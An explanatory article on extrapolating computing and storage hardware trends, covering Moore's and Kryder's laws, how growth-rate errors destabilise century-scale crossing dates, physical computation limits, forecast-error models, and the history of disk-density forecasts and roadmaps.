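# Extrapolating hardware growth over decades and centuries: why the dates are unreliable, and the case for exponential-then-plateau models

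## What does it mean to extrapolate a hardware trend?

Extrapolating a hardware trend means projecting the past improvement in some measure of computing equipment into the future. The measure might be the number of transistors on a chip, the calculations per second that a dollar buys, or the bits that fit on a square inch of magnetic disk. A forecaster who knows the present level and the rate of improvement can calculate the year when the trend will reach a chosen higher level, called the crossing date. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs very little information. The forecaster doesn't have to know which invention will bring the improvement, but does have to assume that the trend will keep its shape, and most disagreements about long-range hardware forecasts are about that assumption.

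### Growth by a constant percentage

Computing hardware has mostly improved exponentially, meaning that each year's gain is a fixed percentage of the current level. If a disk technology improves 40% a year, each yearly gain is larger than the last. The doubling time, or how long the level takes to double, stays the same at a given growth rate. It is slightly over two years at 40% a year and about five years at 15%.

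Constant percentage growth is hard to read on an ordinary graph because the early decades lie flat along the bottom and the last few years take up nearly all the height. Forecasters use a logarithmic vertical scale instead, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, and each is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Constant percentage growth becomes a straight line on this scale, so forecasters can extend it with a ruler.

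A logarithmic scale also makes bad years look small. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, pointed this out in a talk about the industry's finances, which Intel published as Moore's *Keynote Transcript*. The peak of 1984 and the dip of 1985 hardly showed on his chart, though he remembered them as far more traumatic than they looked. A 20% fall covers only a tenth of an order of magnitude, and a chart of computing history may span ten orders of magnitude.

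### Moore's line

The best-known hardware forecast dates from 1965, when the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, what would happen to semiconductor components over the next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) started from cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a fault ruins the whole chip. The cost per working component therefore falls at first and then rises, so there is a number of components per chip at which it is lowest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year.

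Moore had little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points in the original graph: chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, stands for a single transistor. The vertical axis counted doublings, so the points lay close to a straight line, which Moore extended by ten years to about 65,000 components in 1975. In a later memoir, *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he wrote that he had never expected the extrapolation to be very precise.

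Moore's forecast turned out to be quite precise anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the decade for which he had forecast ten. The chips of 1975 therefore held half as many components as forecast, but they were only a year behind schedule. When growth is this fast, errors in level look large and errors in date look small. The reverse is true when growth is slow.

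Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes rather than just extending the line. Annual doubling over those sixteen years implied an increase of about 65,000 times. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon. He thought the third could add at most another factor of four, because components in the newest memory chips were already almost as close together as they could be.

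Of the sixteen doublings since 1959, cleverness had supplied nearly seven, and chip size and finer lines a little over nine. Without cleverness, that rate of nine doublings in sixteen years would mean one about every 21 months. Moore rounded the share from cleverness to half and forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The slope in fact changed at once. Moore later explained that he had counted on a new type of memory chip to keep up the old pace for a few more years, but radiation turned out to corrupt its data.

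This two-year figure is the one usually given for Moore's law today. The law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. Many people quote 18 months instead. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reproduces Moore's denial that he ever said so. He attributed the number to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had combined growth in the number of transistors with growth in their speed to forecast computer performance. The two versions therefore describe different quantities. Over twenty years, doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000, while doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000.

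Kryder's law is the corresponding observation for hard disks. Areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch, rises exponentially, and the cost per byte falls exponentially. The name comes from Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk manufacturer Seagate. Sources disagree on the rate. The Register (2014) gives it as more than a doubling every two years, while Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives a thousandfold gain every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. The figures in the original profile also support more than one rate. Density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion in 2005, an average of one doubling every 23 months, but the last thousandfold gain took at most 15 years, or 18 months per doubling. Another thousandfold gain would take 19 years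 at the long-run average and 15 at the recent pace.

### From a growth rate to a date

The calculation behind those waits is short. Write g for yearly growth as a fraction, so that 15% is 0.15, and R for the required level divided by today's. After one year the technology stands at 1 + g times its present level, after two years at (1 + g)², and after T years at (1 + g)^T. The trend crosses the required level when (1 + g)^T equals R. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

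T = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

T is the wait in years, and adding it to the present year gives the crossing date. Setting R to 2 gives the doubling time.

Suppose a project becomes affordable once a dollar buys a thousand times as much storage as it does now. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. If storage per dollar grows 15% a year, the denominator is 0.140 and the wait is about 49 years. At 40% a year, the denominator is 0.336 and the wait is about 21 years. As a check, a thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, which take about five years each at 15% and two years each at 40%. Counting from 2026, the project becomes affordable in about 2075 at the slower rate or about 2047 at the faster one.

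A linear extrapolation starts from the same present level and 15% improvement this year, but assumes that each later year adds a fixed amount, 15% of today's level, so the gains don't compound. The wait is then (R − 1) / g, or 999 / 0.15 = 6,660 years, compared with 49 years under exponential growth.

| Required gain | Exponential, 40% a year | Exponential, 15% a year | Linear, 15% of today's level a year |
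|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times | 6.8 years | 16 years | 60 years |
| 1,000 times | 21 years | 49 years | 6,660 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 41 years | 99 years | 6.7 million years |

For a doubling, the choice between exponential and linear growth at 15% a year matters less than the choice between 15% and 40%. For a thousandfold increase, the shape of the growth matters far more than the rate. At 15%, each further factor of a thousand adds another 49 years to the exponential forecast, but multiplies the whole wait in the linear forecast by about a thousand.

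New data would take a while to show which trend is right. After two years the exponential trend stands at 1.32 times today's level and the linear one at 1.30, a gap that ordinary yearly noise could easily hide. The linear trend cannot describe the past of any technology that has been improving for decades, because extending it backwards gives a level of zero less than seven years ago. It could still describe the future, since past exponential growth does not rule out a slowdown. Someone who expects constant additions from now on is forecasting that percentage growth will fall from 15% this year to 13% next year and 7.5% by the time the level has doubled.

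### The third shape

Neither kind of extrapolation includes an end to growth. Moore told chip engineers at a 2003 conference that "no exponential is forever" and that their job was to delay forever, eWEEK reported. In an exponential-then-plateau model, the technology improves by a steady factor for some time, and then growth stops or tapers off at a ceiling, the highest level that physics, engineering or cost allows.

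The three shapes are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth is a straight line that climbs without limit. Linear growth is a curve that keeps climbing but gets steadily flatter. The third shape follows the straight line at first and then turns horizontal. The turn may be sharp or gradual. A common smooth version is the S-curve, which starts almost exponentially and flattens towards its ceiling.

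A ceiling on growth can leave the crossing date unchanged, delay it, or prevent the crossing entirely. If the 15% trend continues at full speed until it stops abruptly at 10,000 times today's level, the thousandfold gain still arrives in 49 years, as it would with no ceiling. If the ceiling is at 500 times today's level, the technology reaches it after about 44 years and the thousandfold gain never comes. If growth slows gradually instead, the gain can come late. A forecaster who accepts that a ceiling exists but doesn't know its height therefore cannot honestly give a single year, and has to include a probability that the crossing never happens.

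### Who wants these dates

The most successful users of such forecasts looked only a short way ahead. Brooks describes how designers of desktop computers could plan a machine a couple of years before its launch, because they knew roughly how much memory a chip would hold and how fast processors would run by then. Makers of memory chips knew when their customers would expect the next size. The industry itself was responsible for some of this accuracy. Moore recalled that once companies recognised that a new manufacturing generation arrived every three years, they began to move every two, to get ahead of their competitors. Forty years after his first forecast, he wrote that he could see only "a decade or so ahead."

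Cryptographers have to look further ahead. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker who knows no shortcut must try the possible keys one by one. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, which offsets one doubling of the attacker's computing power. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) judged that 75 bits gave adequate protection at the time, and they wanted secrets to stay safe for twenty years. Assuming that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months, they needed a little over 13 doublings, rounded up to 14 bits, and recommended at least 90. Equipment worth $10,000 then took a year and a half to find a key for the 56-bit US standard. By the same rule, they expected equipment at that price to take less than a week ten years later.

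This is the crossing-date formula solved for the level, with the year fixed. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, offer an online calculator that converts a year to a key size or a key size to a year. NIST, the US standards agency, continues the practice in its draft guidance, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, which takes into account more powerful computing techniques.

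Errors in the assumed growth rate matter relatively little when choosing a key length. Had Blaze and colleagues assumed a doubling every two years, they would have added 10 bits instead of 14, and since long keys take hardly more computation to use than short ones, they could safely guess high. Other users of extrapolation can't add a safety margin so easily. An archivist who promises to keep a collection for fifty years must guess how fast storage will get cheaper to decide how much money to set aside now. Researchers who ask when a computer could run a brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, estimate the computation it would take and then look for the date when hardware will reach that level. A novelist who sets a story in 2300 may want to know how much a computer of that year could store. At 40% annual growth from 2026, it could store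 about 40 orders of magnitude more than today's machines, but at 15% only about 17.

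## Why are dates a century away so unstable?

The wait is ln(R) / ln(1 + g) years, where R is the required gain and g is the yearly growth. Forecasters can be wrong about either, but a mistake about growth is much more serious when the date is far away.

The wait is inversely proportional to ln(1 + g), which is close to the annual growth rate g when growth is modest. If growth is a tenth slower than assumed, the wait is about 11% longer. This adds about one year to a ten-year forecast and 22 years to a 200-year forecast. The wait is also proportional to the logarithm of the required gain, so at 15% growth, a target ten times as high adds 16 years to any forecast.

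A trillionfold gain takes 198 years at 15% annual growth and 290 years at 10%, so a forecaster who assumes 15% when growth is really 10% will be off by 92 years. If growth is in fact 15%, the forecaster would have to misjudge the required gain by a factor of nearly 400,000 to be off by as much.

This helps forecasters who have only a vague idea of how much hardware a distant project needs, but people also disagree about growth rates. Estimates of the doubling time for Kryder's law range from 13 months to about two years, so two forecasters who both rely on it can differ almost twofold about how long the wait will be.

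### Two dates for one quantum limit

Physicists have put dates on targets far beyond anything engineers plan for, and have given enough detail for others to redo the calculations. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could be. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time of h/4E for a system to change from one state to a distinguishable one, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy, so a machine with more energy can compute faster. Lloyd gave his "ultimate laptop" all the energy of its mass and calculated a speed of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory would hold about 10^31 bits, in a plasma at around a billion degrees that Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion.

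Computers at the time performed about 10^10 operations a second, which left a gap of about forty orders of magnitude. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would close the gap in 250 years if the trend continued that long, which he considered "highly unlikely". He regarded Moore's law as a law of human ingenuity and saw no particular reason for it to continue.

Growth of forty orders of magnitude takes 133 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the rate in Lloyd's introduction, that is 266 years. Lloyd's estimate of 250 years fits his figures for memory density, which had risen by eight orders of magnitude in fifty years. At one doubling every 18 months, the same growth takes only 199 years.

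Lloyd's ultimate laptop would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, but he also described a machine that remains ordinary matter and stores bits on its atomic nuclei. It would perform about 10^40 operations a second, over ten orders of magnitude fewer than the ultimate laptop. At two years per doubling, it would arrive only about 70 years sooner. Switching from one popular version of Moore's law to the other changes the date by about the same amount.

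Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, studied the same minimum time. Physicists already knew two lower limits on it, one based on a system's average energy and one on the spread of its energy. Levitin and Toffoli proved that a system can come arbitrarily close to the stricter limit, but can reach it exactly only when the average and the spread are equal. Their paper gives no date, but in Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), Levitin told a reporter that computers would reach the limit in about 75 to 80 years if Moore's law held.

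According to the article, a perfect quantum computer would perform about ten quadrillion (10^16) times as many operations per second as the fastest processors of 2009, for the same energy. That is 53 doublings, which take 80 years at 18 months each and 106 years at two years each. Levitin therefore seems to have assumed 18 months. But the article describes Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, and reports that processors had become about thirty times faster in ten years, which is roughly the same rate.

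Lloyd's date is more than three times as far away as Levitin's, although both used the same law of physics. Lloyd counted all the energy in the computer's mass, though an ordinary computer uses almost none of it. Levitin compared machines per unit of energy. This explains most of the difference between Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude and Levitin's sixteen.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, thought Levitin's estimate extremely optimistic and said that Moore's law would probably last no more than 20 years. Twenty years at 18 months per doubling gives a factor of 10^4, which would leave computers twelve orders of magnitude short of the limit. Aaronson doubted that growth would stay exponential, and did not dispute the limit or the current growth rate. If growth doesn't stay exponential, there is no point in choosing more carefully between 80 and 106 years.

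### Six centuries of Moore's law

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated a limit on computation that no civilisation could exceed. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter eventually recedes beyond reach. Krauss and Starkman imagined machines that travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Even these machines could collect only about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The accelerating expansion also sets the lowest temperature at which a computer can run without spending energy on cooling, and therefore the minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. They concluded that Moore's law could not continue unabated for more than 600 years.

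Krauss and Starkman gave neither the starting level nor the doubling time behind the 600 years, but both are easy to guess. Growing from a single bit to 1.35 × 10^120 takes 399 doublings, which is 599 years at 18 months each and 798 years at two years each. They described the revised Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months to two years, so their "more than 600 years" is an upper bound only at the faster rate.

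Other changes to the calculation matter much less:

- Starting from 10^10 bits, Lloyd's figure for a computer in 2000, removes 33 doublings, or 50 years at the faster rate.
- A more exact treatment of the expansion roughly doubles the energy and so adds 18 months.
- Leaving the computers where the matter is, and sending home only their results, allows about a sixth as many bits. The date then comes four years earlier.

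Nearly the whole paper is about cosmology, which hardly affects the date. The paper discusses the doubling time in only one sentence, but choosing between its two values changes the date by two centuries.

### When bits outnumber atoms

In *The Information Catastrophe* (2020), the physicist Melvin Vopson extrapolated the world's output of data, which grows by the same arithmetic as hardware performance, though it measures something different. He started from 7.3 × 10^21 bits a year and calculated when the accumulated total would pass 10^50, roughly the number of atoms on Earth. He also calculated when creating the data would take as much power as humanity now uses, even if each bit took only the minimum energy that physics allows. A third date, when bits would make up half the planet's mass, depends on Vopson's own hypothesis that a stored bit has mass, which no experiment has yet confirmed.

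| Yearly growth in data | Bits outnumber Earth's atoms | Data production takes today's total power | Bits make up half of Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 years | 4,500 years | 8,800 years |
| 5% | 1,200 years | 918 years | 1,830 years |
| 20% | 340 years | 246 years | 495 years |
| 50% | 150 years | 110 years | 225 years |

Within each column, the date moves by thousands of years as the growth rate changes. The dates differ less across a row. Reaching half the Earth's mass takes about a trillion times as many bits as matching the number of atoms, but at 20% growth it happens only 155 years later.

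Vopson included the 1% case to allow for the constant erasure of old data. In Live Science's *Half the atoms in the planet could be digital data by 2245*, he called his growth rates somewhat conservative and thought the catastrophe could come sooner. The article mentions an estimate of 61% annual growth from the market research firm International Data Corporation. At that rate, the number of bits would reach the number of atoms in about 134 years.

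Vopson also cautioned in his paper that the total amount of data could saturate instead of following his formula if the factors behind its growth level off or reverse. These include a rising population and the spread of information technology in developing countries. If yearly production stayed at its present level, the total would take more than 10^28 years to reach 10^50 bits.

Two versions of Vopson's *The information catastrophe* also show how changing the target affects the date. The abstract in the journal AIP Advances gives today's planetary power consumption as 18.5 × 10^15 watts and expects the power used by data production to exceed it after about 300 years. A later version gives 18.5 × 10^12 watts and about 250 years. Vopson took the lower figure from the International Energy Agency, so the figure in the journal abstract is a thousand times too high.

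At 20% growth, a thousandfold change in the target moves the date by ln(1,000) / ln(1.2), or 38 years. Vopson's formula gives 246 years with the correct figure and 284 with the wrong one, and rounding widens the gap to about fifty years. The published date therefore looked reasonable despite the thousandfold error. AIP Publishing's press release, *Digital Content on Track to Equal Half Earth's Mass by 2245* (2020), gives about 130 years at 50% growth, while the later version gives 110. This is close to the 17-year difference the formula predicts, so Vopson seems to have used the wrong figure in the calculation itself, not just mistyped it in the abstract.

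### How much of the error is noise?

All these authors treat the growth rate as known and constant. But forecasters estimate it from records in which growth varies widely from year to year, so part of the instability could be ordinary statistical error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large this error should be and tested the result on past data.

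They studied the cost of a technology, and their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The typical size of the shocks, K, is the standard deviation of n. The more common method draws a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In the random walk, next year's change starts from wherever the bad year left the cost, so shocks accumulate.

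To forecast T years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average from the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

The T in the second bracket comes from future shocks. The T²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m noisy changes. A small error in the drift produces a forecast error proportional to the horizon, and squaring it gives T². The factor in front accounts for the need to estimate K as well, and it is close to one when m is large. Future shocks and the error in the drift contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and the error in the drift dominates beyond that.

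Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from data before a given date and scored against what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals and beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Each forecast for the remaining 53 used only the five most recent yearly changes. Using so few let them make 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

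The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. They added one number for its strength, the same for all technologies, and chose its value to fit the observed errors. The agreement is therefore partly due to fitting, although that single number worked across nearly all twenty horizons. Forecasts from longer records were more accurate, as expected if drifts are fairly stable.

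Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but it came from fewer technologies and forecasts.

Their hard-disk data cover 20 years, with a drift of −0.58 and noise of 0.32. At that drift, the cost halves about every 14 months. The table below applies their formulas with m = 20 and converts errors in cost into errors in date by dividing by the drift.

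| Years ahead | Typical error in cost, independent shocks | Typical error in date, independent shocks | Typical error in date, with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 4 | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | factor of 8 | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 50 | factor of 90 | 7.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 100 | factor of 4,000 | 14 years | 19 years |

When growth is fast, a large error in the predicted level means only a small error in the date, as with Moore's forecast for 1975. A forecast of cost a hundred years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of thousands, but the predicted date for reaching a given cost is off by only 14 years, or 19 with autocorrelation. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.10, noise of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, the typical error in a date a century away is 31 years.

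As a share of the wait, the disk forecast's typical error falls from 23% at ten years to 14% at a hundred. This is because the model has a true drift that never changes. Over a longer wait, good and bad years partly cancel out, and the main remaining error comes from estimating the drift slightly wrong.

### When the slope itself changes

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate. At a drift of −0.58 a year, the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 58 in a hundred years, which is a drop in cost of about 25 orders of magnitude. If the drift weakens after ten years to −0.10, the rate at which solar modules have been getting cheaper, the logarithm will have fallen by only 5.8 by then. The remaining 52.2 will take another 522 years, so the crossing comes after about 530 years instead of a hundred.

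That delay is twenty to thirty times the typical error from noise, and it is nearly impossible under the random walk model. Twenty years of disk data determine the drift to within about 0.07 (the noise divided by the square root of 20), and the hypothetical change is nearly seven times that size. A forecaster who trusted the model's error bars would have ruled out the kind of event that matters most, yet disk improvement did later slow sharply.

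Less drastic breaks still affect the date more than the noise does. If the drift halves after ten years, the crossing comes after 190 years, and if it doubles instead, after 55. The halving delays the crossing by twice as many years as the doubling brings it forward, so a forecaster who thinks the two equally likely should expect a later average date than the straight line gives.

Gradual changes in the drift also make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the drift changes by a random amount each year, typically 0.03, about a twentieth of its original size. This raises the typical error in the disk forecast by about a tenth at ten years and a quarter at twenty, and more than doubles it at a hundred, from 14 years to about 33. Each change in the drift affects every later year, so this part of the squared error grows with the cube of the horizon.

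Farmer and Lafond noted that plausible processes with a varying drift can make squared errors grow faster than T², and they found no strong sign of this in their hindcasts. But the effect in this example would be easy to miss over twenty years, because it is smaller than the allowance for autocorrelation, which raises the error by about a third at both ten and twenty years.

The drift in a product's cost may change because its cumulative production starts growing faster or slower. On an experience curve, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, however long that takes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this forecasting method on 51 products and technologies and found that it tended to perform about as well as simple exponential trends. The two methods agree because cumulative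 production has grown exponentially for many products. When it grows at a steady rate, the drift in cost is that rate multiplied by the slope of the experience curve.

If the experience curve holds but cumulative production starts growing half as fast, the drift also halves and the remaining wait doubles, even without a new physical obstacle. Growth of just 10% a year would multiply cumulative production almost 14,000 times in a century, and few products could sell in that quantity. An experience curve can describe such a slowdown, but dating it requires a production forecast. Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem in their hindcasts by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. That assumption is reasonable for comparing methods, but it doesn't help anyone forecast a date as far off as 2126.

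### The record beyond ten years

Farmer and Lafond concluded that the structural breaks in their data were too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasting. Their results support this for horizons of up to twenty years. They used the method to forecast the price of solar modules in 2030 from data up to 2013, and put the chance that the price would be higher than in 2013 at about 5%.

Few records are long enough to test long-range forecasts. A record must contain six years of data before the first forecast, so the 20-year disk series allows hindcasts of at most 14 years. Only five of the 53 series are long enough for a 30-year hindcast, and only one, the price of milk in the United States, is long enough for a 50-year hindcast.

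The choice of technologies probably also makes the forecasting record look better than it was. Farmer and Lafond kept those that had improved over the whole period, which nobody could have known at the start. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. This selection makes sense for studying technologies that improve, but a past forecaster would also have made predictions for some that were about to stop improving.

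Expert judgement does not obviously solve this problem. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They recommended using expert opinion alongside trend extrapolation, but noted that the accuracy of expert opinion is much harder to assess.

Farmer and Lafond also suggest that Moore's law may be reasonably valid only over spans of fifty years or less, because studies of computing that reach back before the chip found that the rate of improvement had itself increased over time. An increasing rate would make some distant dates too late instead of too early. A century-long disk forecast is twice as long as that fifty-year limit and five times as long as the longest horizon in their tests. Nobody can run a hundred-year hindcast of disk density or Moore's component counts until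 about 2060, because the data begin in 1956 and 1959 respectively.

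## What happened to forecasts of storage density?

Records of disk density go back far enough to test the many published forecasts that looked ten or twenty years ahead. Some forecasts that extended the growth rate from around 2000 were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more within two decades. Engineers who expected density to stop rising were also wrong, sometimes by larger factors.

### A billionfold gain in uneven steps

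A hard disk stores bits as small magnetised patches along circular tracks on a spinning platter. In 1956, IBM's RAMAC, the first disk drive, had 100 bits per inch of track and 20 tracks per inch of radius, or 2,000 bits per square inch. The densest drive on sale in 2025 stored about 2,130 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch, according to the IBM survey *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026).

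That is a billionfold gain in 69 years, or 35% a year on average. Growth was seldom close to this average for long.

| Period | Bits per square inch at the end | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 780,000 | 50% |
| 1971–1991 | about 100 million | about 25% |
| 1991–2001 | 33 billion | 60%, then about 100% from 1997 |
| 2001–2011 | 744 billion | about 37% |
| 2011–2025 | 2,130 billion | about 8% |

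The rates up to 1991 come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, and the level for 2001 comes from Kryder's 2002 talk, *Future Magnetic Recording Technologies*.

In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), IBM engineers Thompson and Best explained why growth had jumped to 60% around 1991. Older heads read a bit through the voltage it induced in a coil, and this signal weakened as bits shrank. IBM introduced magnetoresistive heads, which detect a bit's magnetic field through a change in electrical resistance and read small bits better. Independent suppliers of heads and disks also increased competition, and the industry moved to smaller drives with shorter design cycles. Thompson and Best suspected that growth was fast partly because IBM had decided to compete through technology, and that progress might have been slower in a normal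 market. Anyone who extrapolated this growth was therefore also assuming that this kind of competition would last.

### When heat flips bits

Each bit on a disk consists of many magnetic grains, a few hundred at the time Thompson and Best wrote. Too few grains make the signal noisy, so engineers who shrink the bits must shrink the grains as well. Halving every dimension quadruples the areal density, but it cuts the volume of each grain by a factor of eight, and with it the energy that holds the grain's magnetisation in place. If that energy is too low compared with the thermal energy, heat alone flips the grains and the disk gradually loses its data. Engineers call this the superparamagnetic limit.

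Grains lose stability abruptly as they shrink because the average time before a grain flips depends exponentially on the ratio of the energy barrier to the thermal energy. Thompson and Best considered grains with a ratio above 60 very stable. In recording experiments, Weller and Doerner saw decay begin at a ratio of about 35. On the common assumption that a grain has a billion chances a second to flip, a grain with a ratio of 60 lasts e^60 billionths of a second on average, or more than three billion years, while one with a ratio of 35 lasts 18 days. Halving every dimension of a grain with a ratio of 60 would lower the ratio to 7.5, and the grain would flip within microseconds.

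Engineers can raise the barrier by choosing a material that is harder to magnetise, but this also makes it harder for the head to write data. Perpendicular recording eased this conflict. The magnetisation points up or down through the disk instead of along the track, which allows a thicker recording layer, larger grains and a stronger field from the head. Thompson and Best thought perpendicular recording might allow two to four times the density, but noted that its enthusiasts had spent millions and produced only doctoral theses and technical papers.

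The large manufacturers adopted perpendicular recording anyway once bits had shrunk to about 30 nanometres across, as Fischetti reported. In his 2005 profile in Scientific American, Kryder expected perpendicular recording to reach 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, and hard drives to reach a terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch in about six. They reached it in 2014, three years late.

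Growth then slowed much further. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM reported in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* that density had grown 14% a year over the preceding eight years and that the rate was still falling. In *Storage Media Update* (2020), David Rosenthal, who writes about the cost of long-term digital storage, showed a density curve that had been flat for about four years.

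### Ceilings that disks passed

The superparamagnetic limit was at least the fourth ceiling that engineers had predicted for magnetic recording. Thompson and Best listed three earlier ones, at 2, 7 and 130 megabits (million bits) per square inch, and called such predictions "dismal failures". The first two predictions expected serious difficulties within five years and a plateau within ten. In 2000, the density of the best drives was nearly 100 times the highest of these three ceilings. In 2025, it was about 16,000 times the highest and a million times the lowest.

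Engineers later removed the obstacles behind the three early ceilings, but heat seemed a more fundamental limit. In *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, Charap, Lu and He (1997) simulated how stored bits decay and projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch for longitudinal recording, the method in which the magnetisation lies flat. Products reached 33 gigabits per square inch by the end of 2001, when laboratory demonstrations had already reached about 100. In 2005 Seagate shipped longitudinal drives with 110 gigabits per square inch, about three times the projected bound.

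The physics in the simulations was not the problem. Charap and colleagues had taken the strength of the available heads and the tolerable level of noise as given, and both could change. Thompson and Best, who expected simple scaling to fail at about 40 gigabits, worked out how far engineers could push each assumption:

- Materials that are harder to magnetise could store two to four times as much energy in the same volume.
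- Bits were about sixteen times as wide as they were long. With a ratio of four to one, grains could have about twice the diameter for the same noise.
- Better error correction could double the density by letting drives read noisier signals.

They concluded that longitudinal recording would reach 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch in less than five years, and it did. They also expected growth to slow within ten years, though not to stop, and it did slow. Density at the time was around 10 gigabits, and they declined to predict with confidence beyond about a hundred times that. Disks reached that level, a terabit, in 2014, when growth was already well below its old pace.

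One successful forecast does not show that a method is reliable, and Thompson and Best admitted that their predecessors had been just as sure that trouble would come within five years. But Thompson and Best knew which physical quantity would cause the trouble and how much further improvement each remedy allowed, so they could forecast a slowdown without specifying a final density.

### Heat-assisted recording arrives fifteen years late

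The next remedy, heat-assisted magnetic recording, took much longer. A laser in the head warms a tiny spot on the disk for less than a nanosecond, which makes the spot easier to magnetise. Once it cools, the material returns to being hard to magnetise, so it can keep very small bits stable.

In *Dr. Pangloss loves technology roadmaps* (2016), Rosenthal tracked how the projected dates for new disk technologies slipped. Seagate's 2008 roadmap showed heat-assisted drives taking over in 2009. In 2013 the company projected them for 2014, and in 2016 it planned to start shipping them in 2017. The 2008 roadmap also included bit-patterned media, disks with a separately formed magnetic island for each bit, for 2013. By 2016 the industry had moved the date to 2021, so they were still five years away.

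Seagate introduced its Mozaic 3+ drives in 2024, fifteen years after the 2008 roadmap's date for heat-assisted drives. Maruccia, in *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*, treats the Mozaic 3+ drives as the first real heat-assisted products. Western Digital, Seagate's main competitor, expects to increase production of its own heat-assisted drives in 2027, according to StorageReview's *WD Maps Out 100TB HDD Roadmap and Performance Breakthroughs for AI Storage* (2026). Bit-patterned media have still not replaced either method.

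Rosenthal's explanation is that moving from a demonstration to volume production becomes steeply harder and more expensive near physical limits. The two best-documented cases are consistent with this. Laboratory demonstrations had reached about 100 gigabits per square inch by late 2001, and products reached that density about four years later. Seagate had demonstrated heat-assisted drives at 1.4 terabits per square inch by early 2016, but the technology took eight more years to reach customers. A laboratory record is therefore good evidence that a density is possible, but the delay before it reaches the market varies, as the growth rate does.

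Manufacturers' roadmaps were similarly optimistic about dates and also projected a return to fast growth. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported a December 2014 projection by the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, an industry group. It projected that density would grow 30% a year and reach 10 terabits per square inch by 2025, enough for a 100 TB drive. The roadmap Rosenthal discussed in early 2016 still projected 30% annual growth, starting the next year. In 2025, the densest drives had about a fifth of the forecast density.

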